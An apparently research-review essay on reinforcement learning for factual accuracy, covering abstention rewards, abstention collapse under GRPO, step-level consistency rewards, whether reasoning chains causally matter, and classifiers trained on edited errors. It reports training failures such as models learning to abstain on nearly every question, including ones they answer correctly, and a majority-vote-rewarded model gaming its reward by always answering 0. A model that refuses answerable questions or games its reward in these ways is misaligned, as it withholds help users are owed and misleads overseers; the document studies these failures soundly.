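A model that would be right with probability *p* can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain when *p* is below 50%. If a wrong answer costs λ instead of 1, the break-even point is

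$$p^* = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The break-even confidence is therefore 80% for a penalty of 4 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) treats TruthRL as the case λ = 1. KnowRL's answer reward (2 for correct, 1 for a refusal, −1 for wrong) breaks even at two thirds, which may be one reason it produced so many refusals.

GRPO is not given *p*, but comparing the responses in a group produces the same rule. A group's average reward is negative exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.375, so the abstention is above average and becomes more probable. If five answers are correct and two are wrong, the abstention is below average and becomes less probable.

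Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four for Llama 3.1 8B. The "two-valued" reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else:

| Documents supplied | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
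| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With documents, TruthRL's rate of correct answers is 7.8 points lower than with the two-valued reward, and its rate of wrong answers is 28.9 points lower. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. Changing the reward for abstention also has roughly the effect expected from the arithmetic. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put the break-even point at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the resulting models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions.

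The rule works less well on unfamiliar questions. Each question in MuSiQue requires several linked facts. Without documents, the TruthRL model answered 24% of these questions and got only a third of those right. Under its own training reward, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, in three ways. None of them improved the model's truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The score on CRAG was 37.2 with the answer reward alone and between 35.6 and 37.0 with the additions. The answer reward alone also raised the reasoning score, from 50.2 to 56.6.

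This is the paper's most direct evidence for not rewarding the reasoning steps, but the reasoning score depends heavily on the answer. Before training, the score averaged 92% for correct answers, 12.1% for wrong ones and zero for abstentions. At those rates, the change in the mix of answers after training would alone have raised the overall score to 54.4%, so about two thirds of the gain could have occurred without better reasoning. Nie and colleagues, who checked the sentences directly, found that rewarding only answers made the reasoning chains worse.

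### When a model stops answering

Answer rewards need a grader too, and a poor one can ruin the training. The main TruthRL experiments used a language model to grade answers. When a simple rule-based grader replaced it, the trained model abstained on nearly every question. It answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and had a truthfulness score of −3.6, which means it got almost none right. If a grader recognises only 60% of correct answers because the rest are worded differently from the reference, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is at least 83% sure. If the grader recognises fewer than half, abstaining always has the higher expected reward.

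A model can also learn to abstain on almost every question when the grading is sound. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers with probability σ(v), where *v* is a learned score. The reward's effect on *v* and the effect of the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference copy are both multiplied by σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. If answering everything would lose points on average, and all the questions share the parameters that determine *v*, the hard questions lower *v* for the easy ones too. Once *v* is very low, both effects are too weak to raise it quickly. The average reward rises towards zero as the model abstains more, so the model appears to be improving.

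The team reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 held-out questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, it stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a fixed +1/0/−1 reward can cause an irreversible collapse. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal.

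GRPO can make the size of the penalty irrelevant, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, its advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% confident could end up with a threshold of 50%.

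TruthRL already has a penalty of 1, so this cancellation does not affect it. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were also easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. A grader that marks correct answers wrong would remove that advantage, which is consistent with the near-total abstention under the rule-based grader.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes making the abstention reward depend on difficulty, from +1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only at deployment. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's activations with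 a small trained probe, so the method still relies on a learned classifier.

### Comparing a step with other attempts

TruthRL would still give full credit to the chain with the false claim that Einstein won his prize for relativity. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* keeps an answer reward but adds a signal for each step, without using a source or a separate classifier. Its premise is that models often encode the correct fact but get it wrong partway through a chain.

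To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 mathematics problems. For each wrong solution, a much larger model found the first sentence that threw the reasoning off. If that sentence contained an error of its own, and did not simply contradict the problem or an earlier line, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question. The small model failed on 33.7% of the problems:

| What went wrong | Share of all problems |
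|---|---|
| An error that the model avoided when asked separately | 22.8% |
| An error that it repeated when asked separately | 3.8% |
| A contradiction of the problem or an earlier line | 7.1% |

The model could therefore get the point right on its own in about 68% of the failures, or 59% according to a second judge.

These "facts" are arithmetic, algebra and theorems. The judge's instructions give 7 × 8 = 54 as an example of a factual error. A model that can multiply will usually correct such a slip on a second try, but it will get a minor poet's dates wrong in any context if it never learned them. KnowRL's starting model answered only five of 300 SimpleQA questions correctly, so the premise may not hold there.

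The test also doesn't separate the effect of context from chance, since a second attempt within the same chain might also have been correct. Another experiment better supports an effect of context. Adding irrelevant conditions to grade-school problems lowered the model's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%.

The method, SSC-GRPO, uses the group of responses that GRPO already samples. For step *k* of one response, the model being trained judges whether each other response *j* supports the step (s = 1), contradicts it (s = −1) or does neither (s = 0). The step's consistency score is

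$$c_k = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, s_{jk}$$

where α is 0.8 if response *j* earned a positive reward and 0.2 otherwise. The program then multiplies the response's advantage *A* by a separate weight for each step:

$$w_k = \text{clip}\left(1 + 0.05 \cdot \text{sgn}(A) \cdot \frac{c_k - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right)$$

Suppose the Nobel question gets four responses. The first is the relativity chain, which answers Bohr. Two others answer Bohr but credit the photoelectric effect, and the last credits relativity but answers Planck. In the first response, the relativity step scores −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −1.4 and gets a weight of 0.95, while the Bohr step scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 and gets a weight of 1.05. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the first response's advantage is 0.58. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.55 for the false relativity step and 0.61 for the true Bohr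 step.

Training therefore still reinforces the false step, only slightly less. Because the weight can't fall below 0.8, SSC-GRPO can't turn a positive advantage negative, whereas FSPO does so when a passage contradicts a sentence. The researchers had reason to limit the weight, since training collapsed when they removed the scaling and clipping.

They compared the methods on four mathematics tests and three factual ones. These are the averages:

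| Model | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.3 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.3 | 43.6 | 45.5 |

The gains are consistent but small. For the first model, five extra problems on the 30-problem AIME 2025 account for 2.4 of the 3.5 points gained over GRPO. On the three factual tests with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SSC-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.9 to 1.7 points but lost to FSPO on one test. The share of problems with errors that the model could avoid when asked separately fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, but this compares the trained model with the original, so ordinary GRPO might have produced part of the drop.

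The method is also subject to the errors of a learned judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with only 76% of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged between pairs of its own responses. The researchers argue that a missed contradiction does no harm because it leaves ordinary GRPO in place. That is fair, but a false alarm lowers a step's weight. The comparisons also made each training update 43% to 46% slower.

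### Errors that every attempt shares

If all four responses credit relativity, the relativity step scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8, while the Bohr step still scores 1.4 because one response says Planck. The false relativity step now gets more reinforcement than the true Bohr step.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are, meaning cases where a model's default answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. Across Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent ones did not. Semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring disagreement between samples, had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

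These were short answers, not reasoning steps, but a widely repeated misconception about Einstein is the kind of error that would turn up in every sample. A different model might not share it. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this low overlap to improve detection by training a probe on a second model's activations, but the probe is another learned classifier.

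The danger is greater when agreement replaces the reference answer entirely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers and learned to give 0 as the final answer to science problems regardless of their content, even when its reasoning had reached the correct result. *TRUER* (2026) examined a training run in which 82% of the late reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. Encouraging more varied answers may not help, since *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a method that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) presents a more optimistic view and aims to explain when majority votes can replace verification. SSC-GRPO is less exposed to this danger because its main reward still comes from correct answers.

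### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Some researchers think developers should not score a model's written reasoning, because training on it can change what the reasoning shows without changing what the model does. But leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

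The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain off after *k* of its *T* tokens and forces the model to answer. If p_k is the probability of the model's original answer at that point and p_T is its probability after the whole chain, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR would be near zero for a model that gave "Niels Bohr" a probability close to one before writing anything. It would also be near zero for a model that worked out the answer in its first few words and checked it in the rest of the chain, so a low CIR doesn't always mean that the reasoning contributed nothing to the answer.

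The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the chain to an answer. A program deletes the answer from the chain, and GPT-4o-mini tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once from the chain alone. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. This is a weak form of verification, because a chain of false statements can score 1 if it points clearly to one answer. The team also calls the measure permissive.

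The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

They then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this gave about five points higher accuracy on average than training with reasoning, so the reasoning chains seem to have contributed nothing there. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. The models were small and the tasks were mostly algorithmic puzzles, but reasoning may well be just as unhelpful for factual questions that a model can answer from memory.

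If an answer would have been the same without a given step, correcting that step can't improve the answer. A true step still has some value to a reader, who could learn from a true statement about Einstein and would be misled by a false one. But it is very weak evidence for the answer, and it could do harm, because someone who checks every step and finds it true may trust an answer that rests on something else. A fact-checking classifier doesn't check whether the answer depends on the steps, so the rise in accepted steps that Jiao and colleagues report is compatible with answers that don't depend on them.

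Two changes to training made the reasoning steps matter more. On eight tasks where both CIR and SR had been close to zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 chains written by a stronger model, without the answers. After reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward raised both measures without any expert chains and left accuracy about the same. But neither addition rewards truth, so a model could score well on both by relying on a false premise.

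A step reward can improve the steps that matter, at least when the model has a passage to work from. Nie and colleagues separately measured support for the sentences on which the answer depended most. In chains that led to correct answers, FaithRL cut the unsupported share of those sentences from 19.3% to 5.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a drop of about 74%. The drop for all sentences in those chains was about 64%.

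## Whether training on edited errors teaches a classifier to find real ones

Rewarding individual steps helps only if the classifier can recognise the errors that models make. A classifier trained on edited text may not, because swapping a name can leave signs that a natural error wouldn't, and the classifier can do well on swapped text by learning those signs without checking any facts. Developers who train on edited text assume that the classifier will recognise real errors, since a swapped name makes a false statement much like one a model might write.

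### Spotting a clash instead of a false fact

The edited sentence about Adelaide Anne Procter, a nineteenth-century English poet, shows how easily this could happen. Her name was replaced with Gene Wilder's, but her dates and profession don't fit him. The pronoun also reveals the swap, because the text still refers to "her active role in social causes" and Gene is usually a man's name.

If the script had instead picked Christina Rossetti (1830–1894), another English poet of the period, the sentence would still be false, but its details would be consistent with each other. A classifier would need to know one of the two women's dates to reject it. A random draw from all the people in thousands of Wikipedia samples will rarely produce such a close match.

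The classifier can also detect a swap from the question, which it reads together with the chain. If the script doesn't edit the question, a question about Procter may come before a chain about Wilder, and the classifier only has to compare the two names to detect the swap.

The published results of Jiao and colleagues fit this explanation. Their smallest classifier, with half a billion parameters, rejected about 97% of the altered chains, though a model that small can't store many facts about minor poets. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family should store far more, but it rejected only slightly more of the altered chains, about 98%. The larger model improved mainly on true chains, accepting about 89% of them, compared with about 70% for the smallest. This evidence is only suggestive, since a classifier can also reject more text just by being stricter, and most of the training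 examples were false.

The unaltered chains pose a different problem because the team labelled them all true. Any natural errors DeepSeek-R1 made when writing them would have taught the classifier to accept the kind of error it is supposed to catch. In the later evaluation, the classifier accepted only 76.85% of DeepSeek-R1's steps. If that share of steps were actually correct, and the same share held for the training chains, a five-step chain would contain at least one false step about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. The training chains were probably more accurate than that because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from Wikipedia text.

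### From whole chains to single steps

A classifier trained on whole chains, as in RELIANCE, has less evidence to use when it judges a single step, because a longer text gives it more chances to detect an error. Suppose a swap creates four inconsistencies in different parts of a chain, and the classifier misses each one 35% of the time, independently of the others. It will miss all four only 1.5% of the time, which equals the error pass rate of the best RELIANCE classifier. But if it is given a single step with one inconsistency, it will miss the error 35% of the time.

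Some inconsistencies disappear when a program splits the reasoning chain into steps. If Wilder's name is in one step and "her" is in the next, neither step looks wrong alone.

A developer could avoid most of this mismatch by labeling each step of an edited chain separately. This would require no extra annotation, because the script that swaps entities can record exactly which words it changed. The classifier would then train on the same kind of input it has to judge later.

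Judging steps separately is a sensible aim. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) introduced REVEAL, a set of model-written reasoning chains with human labels on every step. They prompted four language models to decide whether each chain was correct, either in one verdict or by judging each step and combining the results. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over correct and incorrect chains. All four models scored higher when they judged steps separately, and GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9. However, those models were given instructions and examples for judging steps, while the RELIANCE classifier learned from chains.

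### Early tests of transfer

The most direct tests of whether swaps prepare a classifier for other errors come from 2020 and 2021 and used models that are small by current standards. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) trained a classifier that judges pairs of grammatically linked words instead of whole sentences. For "Bohr won the prize", it would judge separately whether the source supports Bohr as the winner and the prize as the thing won.

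They trained one version on sentences in which a program had randomly swapped words of the same part of speech. For another version, a paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each sentence, and the researchers treated new word pairs in the lowest-ranked versions as errors. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on four kinds of test data:

| Training data | Swapped words | Model-written paraphrases | Correct synonyms | Added content |
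|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Model-written errors | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Model-written errors, synonyms and added content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The swap-trained classifier was nearly perfect on swaps, but on the paraphrases it did no better than always answering "supported", which would have scored 72.7%. It accepted only 29.6% of the synonym test, which consists entirely of correct rewordings. The classifier had learned to reject most changes in wording, which is the danger of training only on edits that introduce errors.

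Training on model-written errors worked much better and also helped the classifier on swaps. However, the labels for those errors are also automatic and agreed with human labels only 82% of the time. The classifier did better on synonyms and added content once its training data included them, so the model-written errors did not cover every case.

A year later, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, repeated the comparison on the output of real summarisation models. They trained classifiers on 50,000 examples made with FactCC's rules or on 40,000 made with the paraphrasing model. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind was consistently over 90%. On human-labelled summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best balanced accuracy was 76.7% for classifiers trained on the rule-based edits and 72.1% for those trained on the paraphrasing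 errors. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, no classifier exceeded 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The difference between the two news sources comes partly from the kinds of errors in them. The researchers sorted the errors by hand and found that 60% of those in the XSum summaries added information that wasn't in the article. Errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries mostly mixed up events that the article did describe. FactCC's rules produced few mix-ups of this kind, nearly all of them from swapped pronouns. The XSum result may also have a simpler cause, because the method treats the original summaries as true even though an earlier team had found unsupported or false content in about 75% of them.

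Natural errors were better training data for XSum. The classifier that judges word pairs reached 78.7% with only 2,000 human-labelled examples, whose labels marked the words at fault. A version that received only one label per summary reached 70.9%. This gap is another reason to label the altered step of a reasoning chain instead of the whole chain.

But the classifier trained on natural errors from XSum scored only 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, far below the one trained on rule-based edits. A classifier trained on real errors can therefore still fail on real errors in a different kind of text. For reasoning chains, labels from one model or subject may not be enough to train a classifier for another.

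Goyal and Durrett also found that accuracy on held-out edits stayed constant during training while accuracy on the human-labelled summaries fluctuated widely. A developer who chooses the final version of a classifier by its score on edits could easily pick a bad one.

### When edits cover too few features

Edited training data has a mixed record on other tasks too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites Huang and colleagues (2020), who found that it didn't help natural language inference models with unfamiliar data. It also cites a study of question answering in which edited examples were worthwhile only if they cost much less than ordinary ones.

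Their explanation is that editing breaks the link between the label and everything the edit leaves unchanged, which removes legitimate clues as well as shortcuts. For example, a picture might show two children eating pizza, with the true sentence "The two children are eating". If every editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the word "two" appears equally often in true and false sentences. A simple classifier will then ignore it and accept "The three children are eating".

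Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model. Suppose there are two decisive features and one accidental feature, and each equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with a variance of 1. At test time, the accidental feature is pure noise. A least-squares fit then gives these results:

| Training data | Weights on the decisive features | Weight on the accidental feature | Test accuracy |
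|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 87.6% |
| Originals and edits to both decisive features | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 | 92.1% |
| Originals and edits to one decisive feature | 0.5 and 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

Editing both decisive features helps, but editing only one is worse than editing neither, because the classifier then stops using the unedited decisive feature as well as the accidental one.

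Entity substitution changes names, dates and similar items, but not verbs. A classifier trained on these edits could learn to ignore verbs and label "Niels Bohr declined the physics prize for 1922" as true. It could also label as true the claim that Einstein won his prize for relativity, if the edits never changed the reason for an award.

To see whether this happens with real text, the researchers sorted human edits of sentence pairs by type and trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model from 2019, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited. The table gives accuracy on four types of edit:

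| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped the model with the same type of edit, but usually worked less well than training on ordinary examples for the other types. Training on insertions lowered the score on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type, worked better than training on ordinary examples for three of the five other types, including one not shown in the table. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

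Training on narrow edits sometimes helps. In a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. The team also improved accuracy on a different inference dataset by mixing more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size. Developers who rely on edits therefore have good reason to vary them, and adding more entity swaps is unlikely to bring the same improvement.

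### Newspaper errors and current models

Those experiments predate current language models, which contain far more factual knowledge and might rely less on shortcuts. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) used a recent model, GPT-5.4, to compare edited errors with real ones. The team works for Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, and began with 234 published corrections. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word, most often a name, 79 a wrong number, 30 a whole phrase, and four a grammatical error.

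The researchers then wrote programs to insert seven common types of error into correct articles. These included wrong names, dates and units, words replaced by their antonyms, and a characteristically Japanese mistake in which the writer writes a name with a character that sounds right but is wrong. For most names, a language model suggested replacements that suited the context, and the program changed every mention in the article. This is much more careful than swapping names at random. When the team inspected the test cases, only 30 contained no factual error, and another 75 could be detected from bad grammar or the replacement alone.

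GPT-5.4 received six worked examples and had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. On the edited articles, its precision was 78.7% and its recall 38.8%, for an F1 of 52.0%. On 147 real errors from the corrections, its F1 was 16.9%. When it only had to find the sentence containing the error, its F1 was 43.8% on edits and 10.6% on real errors.

GPT-5.4 hadn't trained on these edits, so the gap can't come from a shortcut it learned from them. The real errors were therefore harder to find than even careful imitations, and a score on edited text can greatly overstate performance on real text. The comparison doesn't show whether training on edits helps a model find real errors. The team fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the edits but tested them only on more edits, where their F1 scores rose from 10.9% to 36.2% and from 14.7% to 30.8%.

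The gap may also be smaller for reasoning chains. Newspapers print a correction only when the writer and editors have missed the error, so the real errors in the test set looked plausible to professionals. No editor checks a model's reasoning before it reaches the classifier. Some of the newspaper facts are also obscure, such as whether a company's capital was 30 or 35 million yen.

The better of the two fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-5.4 on cases where bad grammar or the replacement itself revealed the error. On a second set of articles, from Wikinews, its F1 was also higher for wrong characters in names (49.0% against 40.8%), but only about half as high for wrong names (22.0% against 43.7%) and wrong dates (16.0% against 34.0%). This suggests that fine-tuning on edits made a small model good at spotting things that look wrong, but it still did badly where the task required knowledge.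 On the Nikkei articles, GPT-5.4 also did best when the surrounding text revealed the error and much worse when it needed world knowledge, which most cases required.

### Where edits resemble natural errors

The same study gives good evidence that entity substitution produces errors like those models make. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 245 false answers that language models gave to questions in JTruthfulQA, a Japanese version of TruthfulQA. In many of them, the model confused one entity with another of the same type, such as Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister of Japan. They found almost no wrong units, misplaced digits or wrong characters, so models seem to confuse entities more often than they make some of the errors people make.

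However, when a model confuses two Japanese prime ministers, the sentence still names a Japanese politician, and the dates may be only a few years off. A program that replaces Procter with Wilder picks an entity of the same type, but not a similar one. Developers could fix this by choosing replacements that share a period, nationality and profession with the original, but more of the edited sentences would then happen to be true.

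Swaps also don't produce errors of omission. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of original and simplified sentences from news stories that professionals had rewritten for young readers. In 42.9% of the pairs, the simpler sentence left out enough to lose the main idea, while only 0.8% contained a substitution that serious. In a licence text from another dataset, the simplified version dropped the phrase "in the Modified Version", which turned a limited permission into a general one, an error that can occur even when every name in the sentence is right.

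The strongest evidence that artificial training data can work on natural text comes from classifiers that are given a source. MiniCheck's model-written training passages improved performance on human-labelled claims. In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter classifier trained on general entailment data. Its F1 for deciding whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported a reasoning step was 88.4%, compared with 85.1% for a prompted 540-billion-parameter model. However, its F1 was only 47.3% for deciding whether a step followed logically from earlier ones.

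A classifier that is given a source has to learn to compare two texts, and this skill can carry over from artificial examples to real ones. A closed-book classifier must also learn the facts themselves, so good results for evidence-grounded classifiers are weak evidence about RELIANCE. The mathematics classifiers of Li, Luo and Du are a closer parallel, and they were weak at detecting fabricated facts.

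### Tests that separate knowledge from a sense of oddity

A test can distinguish a classifier that knows facts from one that reacts to odd text if it varies truth and oddity independently:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Reads naturally | Niels Bohr won the physics prize for 1922. | Max Planck won the physics prize for 1922. |
| Reads oddly | Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922. | Gene Wilder (1825–1864) was an English poet. |

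A classifier that rejects text that reads oddly will be right about Bohr and Wilder and wrong about Planck and Einstein, so it will score 50% if the four groups are the same size. But random swaps mostly produce odd falsehoods, and unaltered text is mostly natural and true. The same classifier could score nearly 100% on a test containing only odd falsehoods and natural truths.

An editor who wants a falsehood to read naturally has to change everything that depends on the altered fact. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to do this for chains of reasoning. In one example, Sean Connery's birthplace changes from Scotland to India or Germany, so a later statement about the distance from Washington to Scotland has to change too. The edits must also leave the answer to the main question the same, so the result is a coherent chain with a false step and a correct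 answer. Labelling every edited step false would be a mistake, because a new step that gives the correct distance from Washington to India is true.

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) replaces entities in linked tables, texts and knowledge graphs. The researchers inspected whether each chain was coherent, whether the new entities matched across sources, and whether the answer still followed. The paper also gives a naturally occurring example of the error its tests target, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash names the wrong intermediate entity but still gets the right answer.

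Developers can also reserve some types of edit for testing, as Joshi and He did. If a classifier trained on swapped names also catches changed verbs and dropped qualifications, it has probably learned more than the signs of a swapped name.

Edits reflect the editor's idea of what errors look like, so a classifier also needs testing on human-labelled natural chains. REVEAL's main set has 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps, written by three language models in response to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough estimates. Five people labelled whether each step was relevant, whether it stated a fact or drew an inference, and whether up to three Wikipedia paragraphs supported the fact. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Jacovi and colleagues put the 18% of chains with the least agreement into a separate set, so the main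 set leaves out many borderline cases.

A closed-book classifier needs labels for whether each step is true, but REVEAL's labels record whether the retrieved paragraphs support it. Of the steps that stated facts, 43.8% had full support and 38.6% had none. In a manual check of 40 unsupported steps, only 19 were false. Most of the others were true but needed more background knowledge to verify, or the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. If a developer counted every unsupported step as an error, a perfect closed-book classifier would appear to miss about half the errors.

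The safer choice is to test such a classifier only on steps that the evidence fully supports or contradicts. This leaves 864 supported steps but only about 200 contradicted ones, which is enough to reveal a severe failure but not to compare two good classifiers. The chains are also short, averaging 3.4 steps, and come from older models such as GPT-3. Current reasoning models write much longer chains with false starts and corrections, so a developer who wants to score those chains should have people label a few hundred of their steps as true or false.

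## What a classifier's score says about how often a model is wrong

An imperfect classifier can still measure a model's error rate accurately if we know how often the classifier accepts true steps and how often it accepts false ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, 900 of them true, and the classifier accepts 80% of true steps and 10% of false ones. It will accept 720 true steps and 10 false ones, for a score of 73%. We can calculate from that score and the two acceptance rates that 90% of the steps are true.

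### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Let *p* be the share of steps that are true, *s* the clean pass rate and *f* the error pass rate. The share of steps that the classifier accepts, *m*, is then

$$m = ps + (1-p)f$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this is (0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

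The best RELIANCE classifier accepted 116 of 131 unaltered chains and 13 of 869 altered ones, so *s* is 88.5% and *f* is 1.5%. At those rates, a model that never made a factual error would score only 88.5%. Jiao and colleagues report raw scores, and the corrected figures below are new calculations from their published counts. It is unclear from the counts which class is "positive", so the last column shows the results if "positive" in the paper's table means false text, which would make *s* 98.5% and *f* 11.5%.

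| Model | Steps accepted | Corrected, true text positive | Corrected, false text positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 82.57% | 93.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B with mathematical training | 73.66% | 82.9% | 71.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.01% | 74.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | 42.24% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| The same model after RELIANCE training | 92.10% | 104.1% | 92.6% |

Depending on which column is used, o1 gets either about one step in 14 wrong or more than one in six. Jiao and colleagues say that they labelled the unmodified samples "positive", which supports treating true text as the positive class. The proportions are consistent with this, since about 16% of the whole dataset is unaltered and 13% of the test set is in the positive class.

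But then the trained model's corrected score is 104%, which is impossible. Whatever the mix of true and false steps, *m* must lie between *f* and *s*, so a score of 92.1% means that the classifier accepted at least 92.1% of this model's true steps or at least 92.1% of its false ones. In the test, it accepted less than 92.1% of each.

Chance could explain some of the excess, because the estimate of *s* rests on only 131 chains and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 93%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the corrected score. If the classifier scores *n* steps, and its error rates come from n₁ true and n₀ false examples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

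$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the classifier scores more steps, which is easy to do. The other two shrink only with more labelled examples. With a small-sample adjustment that the team recommends, and enough scored steps to ignore the first term, the 95% interval is 88% to 100% for o1 and 98.7% to 100% for the trained model.

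Sampling error can explain the 104%, but only if a half-billion-parameter model states almost nothing false, even at a temperature of 1.0. It's much more likely that the test rates don't apply to the steps this model writes, since the test used whole chains with swapped names. If so, the 93% for o1 is unreliable too, even though it looks reasonable.

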